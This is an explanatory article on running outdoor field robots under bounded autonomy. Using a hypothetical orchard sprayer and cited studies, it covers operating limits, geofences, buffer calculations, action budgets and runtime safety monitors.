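# Bounded autonomy for field robots: operating limits and decision logs

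## What bounded autonomy means for field robots

A field robot is a mobile robot that works outdoors or on a site that wasn't built for it, such as an orchard, a mine, a forest track, a pavement or the sea. *I Move Therefore I Learn* (2025), a study of how robots can learn which ground they can cross, describes field robotics as work in outdoor spaces with little or no structure, where the terrain is uneven and human rules close off some areas. Unlike a warehouse robot, a field robot can't rely on flat floors or a dependable wireless network, and its working conditions vary by site and day.

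Bounded autonomy is one way of running a field robot. People decide in advance where, when, in what conditions and at what speed the robot may work, and which actions it may take. Within those operating limits, it acts without human approval. The robot records each choice, and the operator, who is responsible for it at work, later reads the records and changes the settings if the choices were poor. This is a middle ground between constant supervision and none, and much of its appeal is that constant supervision is hard outdoors.

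### Why field robots are hard to supervise

Watching a robot from a distance usually requires video, which needs a good radio link. *BYON* (Sie, Tao and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that 30 to 50% of US farmers have little or no broadband on their farms. Wi-Fi reaches 50 to 100 metres, but fields can stretch for kilometres. Crops also block radio because plants hold a lot of water. A signal weakens with the square of the distance in open air, but exponentially through crops. At the frequencies Sie and colleagues tested, the plants added up to 30 decibels of loss, which leaves as little as a thousandth of the power that would arrive through open air. Their robots stand 40 cm tall among crops that can reach two metres. When such a robot gets stuck, somebody normally has to walk out to it.

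Money and equipment can fix part of this. Sie and colleagues set up a movable base station with a satellite connection that let a person steer a robot by video through thick canopy. Doing the same for a whole country's robots is harder. In *To what extent can current French mobile network support agricultural robots?*, La Rocca, Guennebaud and Bugeau (2025) modelled the load that seeding and weeding robots would place on one operator's network. Their five scenarios ranged from robots that need only satellite-position corrections, through those that stream video for remote monitoring, to those that hand their computing to remote machines. The area the existing network could serve shrank quickly as data needs rose, and in the most demanding scenarios it covered only a very small fraction of the parcels.

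A lost link can also end a job. In *Deploying Foundation Model-Enabled Air and Ground Robots in the Field*, Ravichandran, Cladera and colleagues (2025) sent wheeled robots on 14 missions, with a language model on a remote server planning the steps. Twelve missions succeeded. Lost communication and drift in the robot's estimate of its position caused the two failures, both on the longest task, which averaged 1.2 km. In two of the successful missions, a person had to take over briefly after obstacle detection failed. Ravichandran and colleagues conclude that robots will eventually leave radio range, and that it helps if the software can bring them back without assistance.

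Field robots work long days, and their errors can go unnoticed. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by neural networks that turn camera images and instructions into movement, suggests that some failures outdoors may be invisible at first and accumulate over time. The survey has little direct evidence from farming, but the concern is understandable, since a week of slightly wrong doses looks much like a good week on a monitor. Energy is also limited. According to *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025), sensing and computing add to the energy used for movement on remote missions, and total consumption often determines whether a mission is viable.

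In *One year in a forest*, Boxan, Lauzon and colleagues (2026) ran a robot in a boreal forest for 35 field days over a year, in temperatures from −34 to 25 °C. It had 18 small collisions, mostly with boulders and small trees. It also bogged down in snow 62 times and had to drive back and forth repeatedly to get free. Snow depth alone was a poor guide to whether the robot would struggle. It easily crossed 40 cm of fresh snow in November, but its wheels spun in a similar depth of wet snow in April, so a rule that allowed snow up to 40 cm would have failed in April.

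Farms have their own hazards. *Towards Autonomous In-situ Soil Sampling and Mapping in Large-Scale Agricultural Environments* (2025) lists sprinklers and water pipes whose positions the robot does not know beforehand, objects that its detector may not distinguish from the background, and farm animals that wander through the work area. Conventional navigation software does not specifically account for these animals. Farms also do not reliably keep the public out, since paths and roads run along fields and sometimes through them.

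### Three ways to run the same robot

A hypothetical driverless orchard sprayer makes the alternatives easier to compare. It moves between rows of fruit trees at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, and decides twice a second, or once every 75 cm, whether to spray the foliage beside it. In eight hours without stopping, it travels about 43 km and makes 57,600 decisions. A public footpath runs along one side of the orchard and a stream along the other. Skipping by mistake leaves some leaves untreated, while spraying by mistake wastes chemical and, near the edges, can expose a walker or contaminate the stream.

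Three questions separate the ways of running this sprayer: who approves an action, what confines it, and who looks at it afterwards.

| Arrangement | Who approves an action? | What confines it? | Who looks at it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct supervision | A person, who approves each action or watches one robot continuously, ready to take over | That person's judgement at the time, along with any limits in the machine | Often nobody, since the person was watching |
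| Bounded autonomy | Nobody, as long as the action lies inside the limits | Operating limits that people set beforehand | The operator, using the decision log |
| Full autonomy | Nobody | The robot's own judgement | Nobody has that job |

Approving each action individually is impractical for the sprayer. At one second per approval, a day's spraying would require sixteen hours of approvals. This method suits slower, more important decisions, such as whether to enter a new block of trees. An operator could instead watch the sprayer continuously, but would miss twenty decisions and 15 metres of travel by looking away for ten seconds. Watching a single sprayer all day would also take almost as much of the operator's time as driving it.

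Under bounded autonomy, the farm might confine the sprayer to certain rows, forbid spraying near the path and the stream, and require it to stop in high wind. The operator would then review the log after the shift. The log helps with mistakes that can be corrected later. If the sprayer wrongly skips a tree on Monday, the tree can usually be sprayed on Tuesday, once somebody notices the entry. Reviewing the log can't remove pesticide from a stream, so the farm has to address that risk with limits set before the machine starts. Under full autonomy, the sprayer would decide for itself whether the bank of the stream counts as orchard, and nobody would be assigned to check its decision.

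Real deployments don't always fit one row of the table. A robot lawnmower inside a boundary wire has limits, but few owners study its records, so it meets about half the requirements for bounded autonomy. An operator who has a live map of several bounded robots open is directly supervising them only if the safety of the next action depends on the operator's attention.

### Where the idea comes from

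Bounded autonomy descends from supervisory control, which engineers developed for machines that people could not easily reach. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of undersea vehicles and considered how a person might supervise a partly autonomous one. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined supervisory control as an arrangement in which people set the starting conditions for a computer, monitor it, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it, while the computer runs the loop from sensors to action. Bounded autonomy fits that definition, except that most of the monitoring happens after the work.

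Two conclusions in Sheridan and Hennessy's report apply directly to the sprayer. The first is that such a system can never be entirely closed, because the supervisor must be able to set subgoals. The second is that although the system relieves people of manual control, it still depends on their decisions and is affected by their errors. If somebody draws the no-spray strip along the wrong bank of the stream, the sprayer will follow that incorrect boundary all day.

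The idea of levels of automation also draws on the 1978 undersea report. On the familiar ten-step scale, the computer acts only if a person approves at step five, acts and then informs the person at step seven, and acts and ignores people at step ten. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) made the scheme more useful by dividing the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The sprayer could automatically gather and analyse its images and choose whether to spray, but need a person's approval to change its route. The scale doesn't cover confinement, so a machine that must stay in row twelve can be at the same step as one that may roam the county.

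Adjustable autonomy lets the division of labour shift during the job. Bush and Wang (2017), in *Autonomous Robot Control via Autonomy Levels*, describe a system, built for testing in simulation, that finds a safe route for a relief convoy after an earthquake. The software divides the map into square cells and estimates for each the probability *p* that a vehicle will get across. For a route of *n* cells, the chance of success is the product

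*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

A route through a hundred cells, each with a 99.9% chance of success, has only about a 90.5% chance of success overall. This assumes the cells are independent, which would be false if a rainstorm softened all of them at once. The real estimates are also uncertain, so the software keeps a spread of possible values for each cell and for the route. When the risk to part of the mission may exceed a threshold the operator has chosen, the system can ask for a person, who may override that part of the plan or take full manual control. Bounded autonomy also uses a threshold, but it cannot rely on reaching a person, because a request for help from under a crop canopy may never arrive.

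In *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter on military systems, Schraagen (2024) argues that no machine is fully autonomous, just as no person is fully rational. Schraagen starts from a strict definition by the human-factors researcher David Kaber, under which an autonomous agent must be able to keep functioning in its environment, work without help and govern itself, including setting its own goals. Hardly anything in use today meets that definition, while looser ones include shipboard defence guns from the 1970s that contain no AI. To resolve this, Schraagen draws on Herbert Simon, who held that people reason sensibly about simplified models of the world because their minds cannot handle the full problem. A machine likewise acts autonomously with respect to a simplified model of its surroundings, and it does well only where the model fits.

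The forest robot is an example of a poor fit. When Boxan and colleagues tested one laser-based positioning method with a summer map and winter sensor data, its relative error reached 44.5%. Another laser-based method worked well across most changes of season, so the size of the problem depends a good deal on the method's design.

Schraagen separates "platform autonomy", what the machine does by itself once it is running, from "mission autonomy", in which people, not the machine, decide what it should do and within what constraints. With the shipboard guns, operators set the range of speeds and the angles of approach that count as a threat, then switch the system on. It then engages any target that matches, including friendly ones. The choice of bounds matters so much because the system can stay within them and still cause a disaster.

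Linda Eggert, another contributor to the same book, objects that human control before a machine starts does not show that control afterwards is unnecessary. Schraagen grants this, but replies that if a machine's behaviour deviates from the constraints people gave it, testing should have caught the problem. However, nobody can test a field robot in every combination of mud, foliage and low sun, so a record of what the robot did is often the first evidence of how it behaves in untested conditions. Schraagen includes evaluation after deployment among the human tasks, and a decision log provides evidence for that evaluation.

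If limited abilities are enough to make a machine's autonomy bounded, then every machine has bounded autonomy, and Schraagen's term doesn't distinguish a well-run sprayer from a reckless one. The table above therefore classifies cases by whether people set limits and whether they carry out reviews. By this definition, even a mediocre robot can have full autonomy. Full autonomy is most dangerous in such a robot, because its model of the site is poor and nothing outside the model restrains it.

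### Operational design domains and geofences

A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its designers built it to handle, which can include terrain, weather, light, time of day, speed and traffic. Each site sets its own operating limits, which must lie inside the ODD. If the sprayer's maker designed it for dry ground in daylight, a farm may restrict it further, for example to weekday mornings in the northern rows, but may not send it out at night.

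Many machines that people call fully autonomous have an ODD with firm limits. Robotaxis, for example, drive with nobody at the wheel, and their services have made much of the scepticism about self-driving cars in Schraagen's chapter outdated. But they carry passengers only within areas that the company has mapped and opened for service, and the company examines records of their driving, so they are bounded in the sense used here. In everyday speech, "fully autonomous" means only that no person approves each action. Legal usage differs, and European machinery law has its own definition of autonomous mobile machinery.

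The geographic limit is a geofence, a virtual boundary that the robot must stay inside or outside. In the simplest form, software stores the boundary as a list of coordinates and repeatedly compares it with the robot's estimated position. The sprayer would need one fence around the orchard and others around the strips beside the path and the stream. A geofence's reliability depends on how accurate the position estimate is. On a forest route where brush grew up to two metres high in summer, Boxan and colleagues found that a receiver using a single satellite frequency band obtained its most precise kind of position fix for only 56% of readings, even with corrections applied after the drive. A multi-band receiver managed 75%. A robot that misjudges its position by two metres can cross the boundary while its software still places it inside. A geofence also restricts only where the robot goes,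 so on a windy day the sprayer can stay within its boundary while the spray drifts over the footpath.

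## Setting the operating limits

The people who set a robot's limits have to start with what could go wrong at the site, because a boundary on a map doesn't protect the robot from hazards such as wind. They list the hazards, turn each one into a limit on something the robot can measure, choose a value for it, and test all the limits together in simulation and then on the ground. The arithmetic is easy. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the right quantity to measure and being realistic about how inaccurate the robot's position estimate may be.

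Javed, Ul Muram and Punnekkat (2021) describe a three-step version of this procedure in *Controlling interactions with other systems*, part of the University of York's guidance on assuring autonomous systems. Analysts study the hazards, concentrating on anything that moves, then define geofences against them and check in simulation that the geofences are adequate. The worked example is an electric quarry with driverless haulers, modelled in simulators from Volvo Construction Equipment. Javed and colleagues use "geofence" broadly, to include limits on visiting hours and on the number of vehicles in a zone, but their method doesn't cover limits on pesticide dose, and it ends at simulation. The orchard sprayer would need those extra limits and a trial among real trees.

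Standards help with vocabulary and method but mostly leave the values to whoever does the risk assessment. ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023), gives rules for describing an ODD. ISO wrote it for automated cars, and much of its detail concerns lanes, junctions and road signs. Users may add their own attributes if they say how to measure them, so a farm could add soil moisture or crop height.

For farm machines, the equivalent is ISO 18497, which was published as a single document in 2018 and replaced by four parts in 2024. Part 1 of ISO's *Agricultural machinery and tractors* (2024) contains the design principles and definitions. Part 3, on autonomous operating zones, covers the systems that keep a machine inside its zone but explicitly excludes the zone itself, so even when a manufacturer fully complies with Part 3, the farmer still has to decide where the boundary goes. Neither part applies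 to forestry or to work on public roads. For mines, ISO 17757 (second edition, 2019) sets safety requirements for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines and for the systems and infrastructure around them. European machinery law has its own requirement about the space in which such machines move.

### Listing the hazards

A machine can cause harm even when nothing is broken, so a list of hazards should cover normal operation as well as failures. ISO uses the term "hazardous function" for anything the machine does in normal operation that can cause harm, such as driving or, for the sprayer, spraying. ISO also defines obstacles broadly, to include rocks and trees that could damage the machine, people and animals that the machine could hurt, and bad ground.

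The series is mainly about injury to operators and bystanders. An annex that matches Part 1's clauses to the EU's Machinery Directive marks pesticide application rate and drift as "not covered". A farm that worked only from the standard could easily leave the stream off its list.

One systematic way to build the list is a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which the York method's developers had used in earlier work on quarries. Analysts take each function and ask what follows if it happens too early, too late, too much, too little or in the wrong place. For the sprayer's nozzle, "too late" could mean a valve that closes half a second after the end of a row, when the machine has moved another 75 cm. In the simulated quarry, Javed and colleagues examined a hauler that reached the loading zone early with failed brakes, and messages from the central server that arrived incomplete or wrong.

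A first list for the sprayer might look like this. The values are illustrative.

| Hazard | What the robot can measure | Possible limit |
|---|---|---|
| Machine rolls into the stream | Distance to the bank | Stop at least 2.35 m short |
| Spray drifts onto the footpath | Wind speed, distance to the path | No spraying above 4 m/s of wind, or in the rows nearest the path |
| Machine meets walkers | Time of day, distance to a person | Weekday mornings only; stop if anybody comes near |
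| Machine slides or tips | Pitch and roll angle, wheel slip | No driving on slopes above 10% |
| Camera misjudges foliage in poor light | Light level | No spraying below a set brightness |
| Detector sticks on "spray" | Litres released | One tank, then a person renews permission |

Some hazards can't be turned into limits in advance. A keep-out zone needs coordinates, so it can't cover sprinklers and pipes whose positions nobody has recorded. The farm can survey them first or rely on the robot's obstacle detection, which is weaker protection and should be listed as a remaining risk.

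### Making a limit measurable

"Don't spray in strong wind" is an instruction for a person. Barak Or (2026), in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*, a review of safety checks on AI-driven machines, uses a form that software can evaluate. Each limit becomes a function *c* of the proposed action *a* and the estimated state of the world *s*, and the action passes if

*c*(*a*, *s*) ≤ 0

For a wind limit of 4 m/s on spraying, *c* is the wind speed minus 4. The cautious version checks the worst state consistent with the measurements rather than the best estimate. If the sprayer's wind gauge reads 3.6 m/s and may be off by up to 0.5 m/s, the worst case is 4.1 m/s and the nozzle stays shut. A less accurate sensor therefore makes the same limit stricter in practice.

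ISO requires similar precision in describing an ODD, because choosing a broad category admits everything below it. A vehicle that can cope only with light rain, under 2.5 mm an hour, needs that figure in its description, since the entry "rain" would include a downpour. Similarly, everything inside a zone belongs to the ODD unless the description explicitly excludes it. Forgetting a detail therefore widens the permission, as when nobody excludes a pond in the middle of the orchard.

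Limits can also depend on one another or on duration. In ISO's examples, a vehicle may travel at 70 km/h in dry weather but only 40 km/h in rain, and a boundary may allow heavy rain for up to two minutes. Duration limits are useful in a gusty orchard. If the sprayer stopped at every wind reading above 4 m/s and restarted at every reading below it, it would keep switching on and off when the wind hovered around 4 m/s. A better rule might stop it when the one-minute average passes 4 m/s and let it resume only after ten minutes below 3 m/s.

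ISO also distinguishes the conditions a system can handle from those it will encounter in a particular place, which it calls the target operational domain. The orchard's domain includes frost, fog and occasional school groups on the footpath, even if the manufacturer did not plan for them. Comparing the two descriptions line by line shows which conditions the operating limits must exclude.

A precise limit doesn't help if it is set on the wrong quantity. Snow depth was a poor predictor of where the forest robot would get stuck, so no limit on depth would have worked well. Wheel slip, the difference between how fast the wheels turn and how fast the machine moves, is closer to the actual problem, but the robot can detect it only once it has started to slip.

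### How far from the edge

Keep-in and keep-out zones are the most familiar limits. A keep-in zone is the safer default, because a mistake in drawing it usually leaves out some ground the robot could have worked. With keep-out zones alone, the robot is allowed to enter any area that nobody thought to forbid. The sprayer would have one keep-in zone around its rows and keep-out zones within it. The keep-out zones would take precedence wherever the two overlap.

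The robot can't wait until it reaches the line before it reacts. It needs a buffer, whose width is

buffer = speed × delay + speed² ÷ (2 × braking) + position error + margin

The delay runs from the moment the robot measures its position to the moment the brakes bite. The second term is the distance it covers while braking. The sprayer travels at 1.5 m/s. With a delay of 0.4 s, braking of 1.5 m/s², a position error of 0.5 m and a margin of 0.5 m, the buffer is

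0.6 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.35 m

If the position error grows to 2 m, as it might under dense foliage, the buffer becomes 3.85 m.

For a warehouse robot, Or gives nearly the same formula, but omits the position term and subtracts the uncertainty from the measured clearance instead. The two methods are equivalent. At 1.2 m/s, the robot needs 0.95 m to stop, so it must not go ahead if a blocked view leaves only 0.8 m of reliable clearance, however high its planner's confidence.

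The buffer costs land. In a square block with sides of length *L*, a buffer of width *b* on all four sides removes a share 1 − (1 − 2*b*/*L*)² of the area. For a block 100 m on each side:

| Speed | Position error | Buffer | Share of the block lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s | 0.5 m | 2.35 m | 9% |
| 1.5 m/s | 2 m | 3.85 m | 15% |
| 0.75 m/s | 0.5 m | 1.49 m | 6% |
| 0.75 m/s | 2 m | 2.99 m | 12% |

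At these speeds, a better position fix reduces the buffer more than driving slowly does. Cutting the error from 2 m to 0.5 m saves 1.5 m of buffer, while halving the speed saves less than 0.9 m. Speed matters more for faster machines because braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 5 m/s, delay and braking alone add more than 10 m. Buffers also take up a larger share of small blocks. On a square with 50 m sides, the same two buffers at full speed take 18% and 28% of the area.

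A farm can reduce this loss by matching the buffer at each edge to the hazard there. If only the stream and footpath sides need the full 2.35 m, and there is spare ground at the other two edges, the loss in the larger block falls to under 5%. The sprayer could also work closer to the edge at half speed, though it would have to start slowing about 2.65 m away.

A buffer of 2.35 m can be too small for several reasons. The position error has to be a figure the robot rarely exceeds, because an average error of 0.5 m means many readings are worse. The formula also applies to the outermost part of the machine, so if the satellite antenna sits in the middle of a sprayer 1.5 m wide, the buffer needs another 0.75 m. The buffer also only accounts for where the wheels stop. Spray carries further, so the no-spray strip along the stream needs its own width, set by the chemical's label and local rules.

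### Hours, weather, slope and speed

Operating hours are the simplest limit to apply, since the robot needs only a clock. Javed and colleagues call such time limits periodic geofences and use them to halt the haulers during site visits and to allow movement only towards the parking places at the end of the day. But hours are often a proxy for another condition. An 08:00 to 18:00 limit meant to guarantee daylight works in June but fails in December. If the hazard is poor light, the limit should be on light level, whereas hours make sense for avoiding walkers, provided somebody checks when people use the path.

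For weather and visibility, ISO 34503 lists temperature, wind, rain, snow, airborne particles and illumination. It also counts connectivity as an environmental condition, which suits field robots well. A farm could reasonably forbid the sprayer from entering rows with no radio coverage unless it can finish them or come back without help. The sensor's position matters as much as the threshold. A wind gauge on a low machine between rows of trees may show almost no wind while the air above the canopy carries spray towards the path.

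Slope limits protect against tipping and sliding, and they also help keep the stopping distance within the buffer. The braking figure of 1.5 m/s² applies to level ground. Downhill, gravity works against the brakes. With the same braking force, the sprayer's 0.75 m braking distance becomes about 2.15 m on a 10% slope and more than 20 m on a 15% slope. If the orchard slopes down towards the stream, the sprayer would overrun a 2.35 m buffer calculated for level ground and end up in the water. Wet grass also lengthens the braking distance. Halving the braking to 0.75 m/s² adds 0.75 m on level ground. The farm can make the buffer wide enough for the worst ground it permits, or lower the speed limit on slopes and in the wet.

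Speed is the easiest of these limits to adjust, but changing it can push the machine past another. The dose of chemical per metre of row is the nozzle's flow divided by the machine's speed. A sprayer that slows from 1.5 to 0.75 m/s near the stream without reducing its flow doubles the dose where an overdose would do the most harm. A rule that slows the machine therefore needs a companion rule that reduces the flow, and any rule that stops it must also shut the valve.

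### Tool, dose and action budgets

Tool limits define which actions the robot may take. It may open the nozzle only in listed rows, only while moving, and only with the product that the operator has loaded and confirmed. Dose limits cap the amount per metre, per tree or per block. Enforcing them requires a flow meter as well as a count of commands, because a leaking valve releases chemical without any command.

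A budget caps how much the robot may do in total before a person has to renew its permission. A recent example involves a laboratory machine rather than a field robot. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an AI agent decide which samples to run through a chemical analyser. A researcher first approved the objective, the measuring method, the permitted samples and a maximum number of injections (one injection is one run of one sample). The agent needed no further approval within those limits. At one stage it worked for almost eight and a half hours without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 samples and analysing 16 results.

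Budgets can also change how a machine works. In the physical campaign the researcher asked the agent to measure every sample, so Liu and colleagues tested fixed budgets by replaying stored data from the same 28 samples. The agent never found the best sample with one or two injections and always found it with eight or more. Under tight budgets it typically measured the best sample at about its seventh injection. When it had enough injections for all 28, it went through them in order and did not reach the best until the 21st. Liu and colleagues ran that largest budget only once, so the difference could be chance. The effect would carry over to the sprayer only if the software considered the remaining budget when choosing where to spray, because a plain cap would just stop the machine partway down a row.

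Outdoors, a budget mainly limits the damage from an unnoticed error. If each spray action releases at most 0.1 litres, a budget of 5,000 actions limits the worst case to 500 litres. The sprayer would release that much in about 42 minutes if the detector stuck on "spray" and every decision opened the nozzle. If the tank also holds 500 litres, the best time to renew the budget is at the refill, when the sprayer is back at the yard with a person beside it. Requesting renewal in the middle of the orchard is unreliable because the trees may block the signal.

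Five hundred litres is still a lot of misapplied spray, so a short-range budget can be added within the long-range one. A limit of 20 consecutive spray actions would stop a stuck detector after 10 seconds and 15 metres. But in a mature orchard with unbroken foliage, 20 consecutive sprays are normal and would constantly trigger the limit, so its value must be based on the actual foliage.

A limit also depends on which actions count towards it. In the laboratory, 11 injections made before the researcher approved the campaign and one test run with pure solvent did not count. A farm would likewise have to decide whether flushing the nozzles or returning to a missed tree counts.

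### Fixed and changing zones

The York method distinguishes four kinds of geofence, and the simulated quarry needs more than one of them. Static zones are fixed in place. One surrounds the loading point, which holds a single hauler at a time. A second hauler arriving at the entrance requests permission from the central server and queues until the first has left. Dynamic zones move with a hazard. Each hauler has a capsule-shaped zone around it, with an outer yellow range in which it slows down or stops and an inner red range that marks the emergency stopping distance. Periodic zones apply at set times. Conditional zones depend on the situation. For example, a vehicle may join a platoon, a group travelling close together, only if its speed matches theirs.

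Zones that can change recover a lot of working time. Without them, the quarry would have to permanently close any area where a maintenance team sometimes works. They also handle problems that can't be mapped in advance. When the simulated hauler lost its brakes, the system blocked the area around it and directed the other haulers out of its way.

Their weakness is that a person or system has to send each change to the machine. Javed and colleagues use static zones as a backstop for this reason. If the connection drops, or the server sends a hauler along the wrong path, the fixed boundary still confines it. Connections on farms are worse than in most quarries. If a row closes because someone is walking there and the message takes ten seconds to reach the sprayer, the machine travels another 15 metres, more than six times the buffer calculated above.

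A sensible arrangement is to let the sprayer work the rows beside the footpath only while it keeps receiving confirmation that the path is clear. Its permission would lapse automatically when the confirmations stop. Poor radio reception would interrupt some work, but a lost message couldn't leave a dangerous row open. Permission would also depend on the current position fix. If the buffer widens from 2.35 to 3.85 m when the satellite signal deteriorates, a sprayer that was working legally 3 m from the edge is now out of bounds and needs a fallback, such as stopping until the fix improves.

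### Tight or wide limits

Tightening a robot's limits reduces the risk of harm but also the amount of work it gets done, so the choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. If a needless stop costs £10 in lost time, and spraying the footpath costs £5,000 in clean-up and compensation, stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of spraying the path exceeds 10 ÷ 5,000, or 0.2%. The same calculation would give a much higher acceptable chance of wrongly skipping a tree, because the sprayer can treat it the next day. The calculation is unreliable for the stream and for injuries, where the harm may be permanent and the price is mostly guesswork, so those limits should be tight whatever the result.

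It is usually safer to start with tight limits and widen them after people have reviewed the logs. But operators who deal with thirty pointless stops a day learn to clear them without looking, and may miss one that matters. Tight limits also need a quick, recorded way to change them, because people find ways around a limit that blocks legitimate work. In the laboratory, about 20 minutes after approving a budget of 20 injections, the researcher decided to measure every sample and wanted 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the stored record, bypassing the approval step. No harm came of it, and the campaign used only 20 injections, but Liu and colleagues count it as a flaw in their design. A farm manager might do the same to a wind limit when rain is forecast for the next day.

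Each limit on the sprayer's list may look reasonable, yet together they can leave almost no time to spray. Say the farm allows spraying for 45 hours a week, the wind is low enough for 60% of those hours, and the leaves are dry enough for 70%. If wind and leaf dryness are unrelated, about 19 hours remain. Fewer will remain if calm mornings are also the dewy ones.

### Testing the set

Simulation is useful for testing combinations of conditions. A farm can run the proposed limits against last season's weather records to see how many working hours would have fallen within them, which takes an afternoon and needs no robot. The quarry study is a reasonable model for simulating the machine's own behaviour. Javed and colleagues simulated normal work, then vehicle failures, communication failures and blocked paths, and used the results to choose sensible zone sizes. But a simulation can't reveal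 facts that were left out of it. If it assumes braking of 1.5 m/s² on every surface, the 2.35 m buffer will always pass, even if the real robot brakes less sharply on some surfaces.

ISO asks for field tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it. Testers should run the sprayer along ordinary rows, then straight at the edge of the zone, and then try to start it where it should not start, such as after dark or on the wrong side of the fence. The tank should hold water. The runs should include the steepest permitted slope, wet grass and the rows with the worst satellite reception, because the buffer depends on all three. Testers should also unplug the wind gauge to check that a missing reading counts as a breach, since software often treats it as zero.

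If the sprayer approaches the boundary 30 times and never crosses it, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, at the 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a crossing, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the test. This is a good reason to leave a physical barrier, such as a bank or a row of posts, beside anything the robot must never reach.

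Teams can also easily test the limits that come up in normal work and forget the emergency ones. In the laboratory campaign, software checks refused or deferred 12 of the agent's 465 tool calls, for reasons such as a full queue or a sample already waiting. The emergency stop was never used, so its behaviour in real operation remains unknown.

Limits that are too tight are easy to spot in operation because the robot keeps stopping, and the pattern of stops usually points to the cause. Stops in one place suggest a badly drawn boundary or poor satellite reception, while stops at one time of day suggest low sun or the afternoon wind. Rapid stopping and starting suggests that the robot halts and resumes at the same threshold value.

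When limits are too wide or missing, they never trigger a stop, so the robot appears to be working well. A wind limit that hasn't triggered all season may mean that the summer was calm or that trees are sheltering the gauge. Comparing the robot's readings with those from a nearby weather station would show which. For the boundary, the useful figure is the closest the sprayer has come to the line. If it has repeatedly stopped 20 cm from the stream without an alarm, the buffer has already failed, and only the margin has kept the machine out of the water.

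## Keeping the robot inside its limits

A limit protects the stream only if the sprayer applies it before the wheels turn or the valve opens. A runtime monitor does this, separately from the planner, the software that chooses the robot's next action. The monitor checks each action the planner proposes against the limits and the quality of the sensor data before any command reaches the motors or valves. A monitor can be far simpler than a planner, because checking that a speed is safe at a given distance from the bank is easier than working out how to treat an orchard.

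Engineers can make the monitor's checks very reliable. It is harder to give the monitor accurate information about the site and to decide what the robot should do when the monitor blocks an action.

### From proposal to command

Each check, as Or describes it, takes four inputs: the proposed action, the estimated state of the world, the limits in force, and evidence about how far to trust the estimate. That evidence might be the position error the satellite receiver reports, a fault flag on a sensor, or a sign that the camera image is unlike the training data. The check has five possible outcomes.

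| Outcome | What happens | Example on the sprayer |
|---|---|---|
| Authorise | The command goes through unchanged | Drive on and spray in the middle of a row |
| Modify | The robot carries out an altered command | Drive on, but more slowly |
| Block | The action doesn't happen, and work continues | The valve stays shut beside the footpath |
| Fall back | A prearranged behaviour replaces the plan | Stop with the valve shut until the position fix improves |
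| Escalate | A person decides | An unfamiliar object lies across the row |

The cautious wind check in the last section used the highest wind speed consistent with the gauge. A monitor has to do this for every limit at once. If *U* is the set of all states consistent with the measurements, and each function *c*ₖ is zero or negative when limit *k* holds, the monitor computes

*q*(*a*) = the largest *c*ₖ(*a*, *s*) over every limit *k* and every state *s* in *U*

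and authorises the action *a* only if *q*(*a*) ≤ 0. In words, the action must respect every limit wherever the robot might really be.

Suppose the sprayer is standing in a row, an estimated 3.2 m from the stream, and the planner proposes driving towards the bank at 1.5 m/s. At that speed, the sprayer needs 1.85 m to react, brake and keep its margin. If the position error is 0.5 m, the bank is at least 2.7 m away and the action passes. If the error is 2 m, as under dense foliage, the bank may be only 1.2 m away and the action fails by 65 cm. One broken limit is enough for a refusal, even if the wind is calm and the slope is dry.

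A monitor also has to respond in time. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* warns that time spent on diagnosis can cause the collision the monitor is meant to prevent. Monitors built on large AI models run about one check a second, and the sprayer travels 1.5 m in that time. Some lighter monitors respond in under 100 milliseconds, before the sprayer has moved 15 cm. A slow model may be good enough to judge whether the foliage looks diseased, but the sprayer needs a fast monitor to check its distance from the bank.

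### Backups, filters and barriers

The Simplex arrangement pairs a complex controller with a simple backup that engineers trust. The complex controller drives for as long as the backup could still bring the machine to safety. The switching rule depends mainly on how far the machine would travel after the backup takes over, because the switch has to happen while that much room is left. On the sprayer, the backup could be a circuit that shuts the valve and applies the brakes, stopping the machine within 1.35 m from full speed on level ground. Engineers can test that circuit far more thoroughly than a neural network that reads foliage, and the manufacturer can update the network without changing the circuit. But switching to the backup usually ends the job, at least for a while.

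A safety filter is gentler. It replaces a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one. In the example above, with the bank possibly 1.2 m away, the highest permitted speed *v* is the solution of

0.4*v* + *v*² ÷ 3 + 0.5 = 1.2

which is about 0.97 m/s, so the sprayer can creep on instead of stopping. The monitor repeats the calculation as the distance shrinks. Filters suit commands that vary on a scale. There is nothing halfway between opening the valve and leaving it shut, so a forbidden spray action is simply blocked. Slowing down also raises the dose per metre unless the flow falls too, so the filter has to treat speed and flow as one command.

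A command can be permitted now and still carry the machine to a point where no permitted command remains. A control barrier function is designed to prevent this by restricting how quickly the robot may use up its margin. It is a function *h* that is positive inside the limits and zero at the edge. The robot must always satisfy

*ḣ* + *αh* ≥ 0

where *ḣ* is the rate at which *h* changes and *α* is a positive constant. Put into words, the margin may shrink no faster than in proportion to the margin that is left. Let *h* be the distance to the edge of the buffer and *α* be 0.5 per second. Four metres out, the sprayer may approach at up to 2 m/s, which doesn't affect it. At two metres the cap is 1 m/s, at half a metre it is 0.25 m/s, and at the edge it is zero. If the sprayer somehow ends up past the edge, *h* is negative and the inequality requires it to move back.

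Engineers often combine a barrier, which defines the permitted commands, with a filter, which selects the permitted command closest to the one requested. This guarantees mathematically that the robot stays inside its limits, provided that it starts inside them, knows its exact position, carries out each command as specified, and always has at least one permitted command. None of these conditions is certain outdoors. A barrier also can't establish whether the position estimate is valid or whether site rules allow the job.

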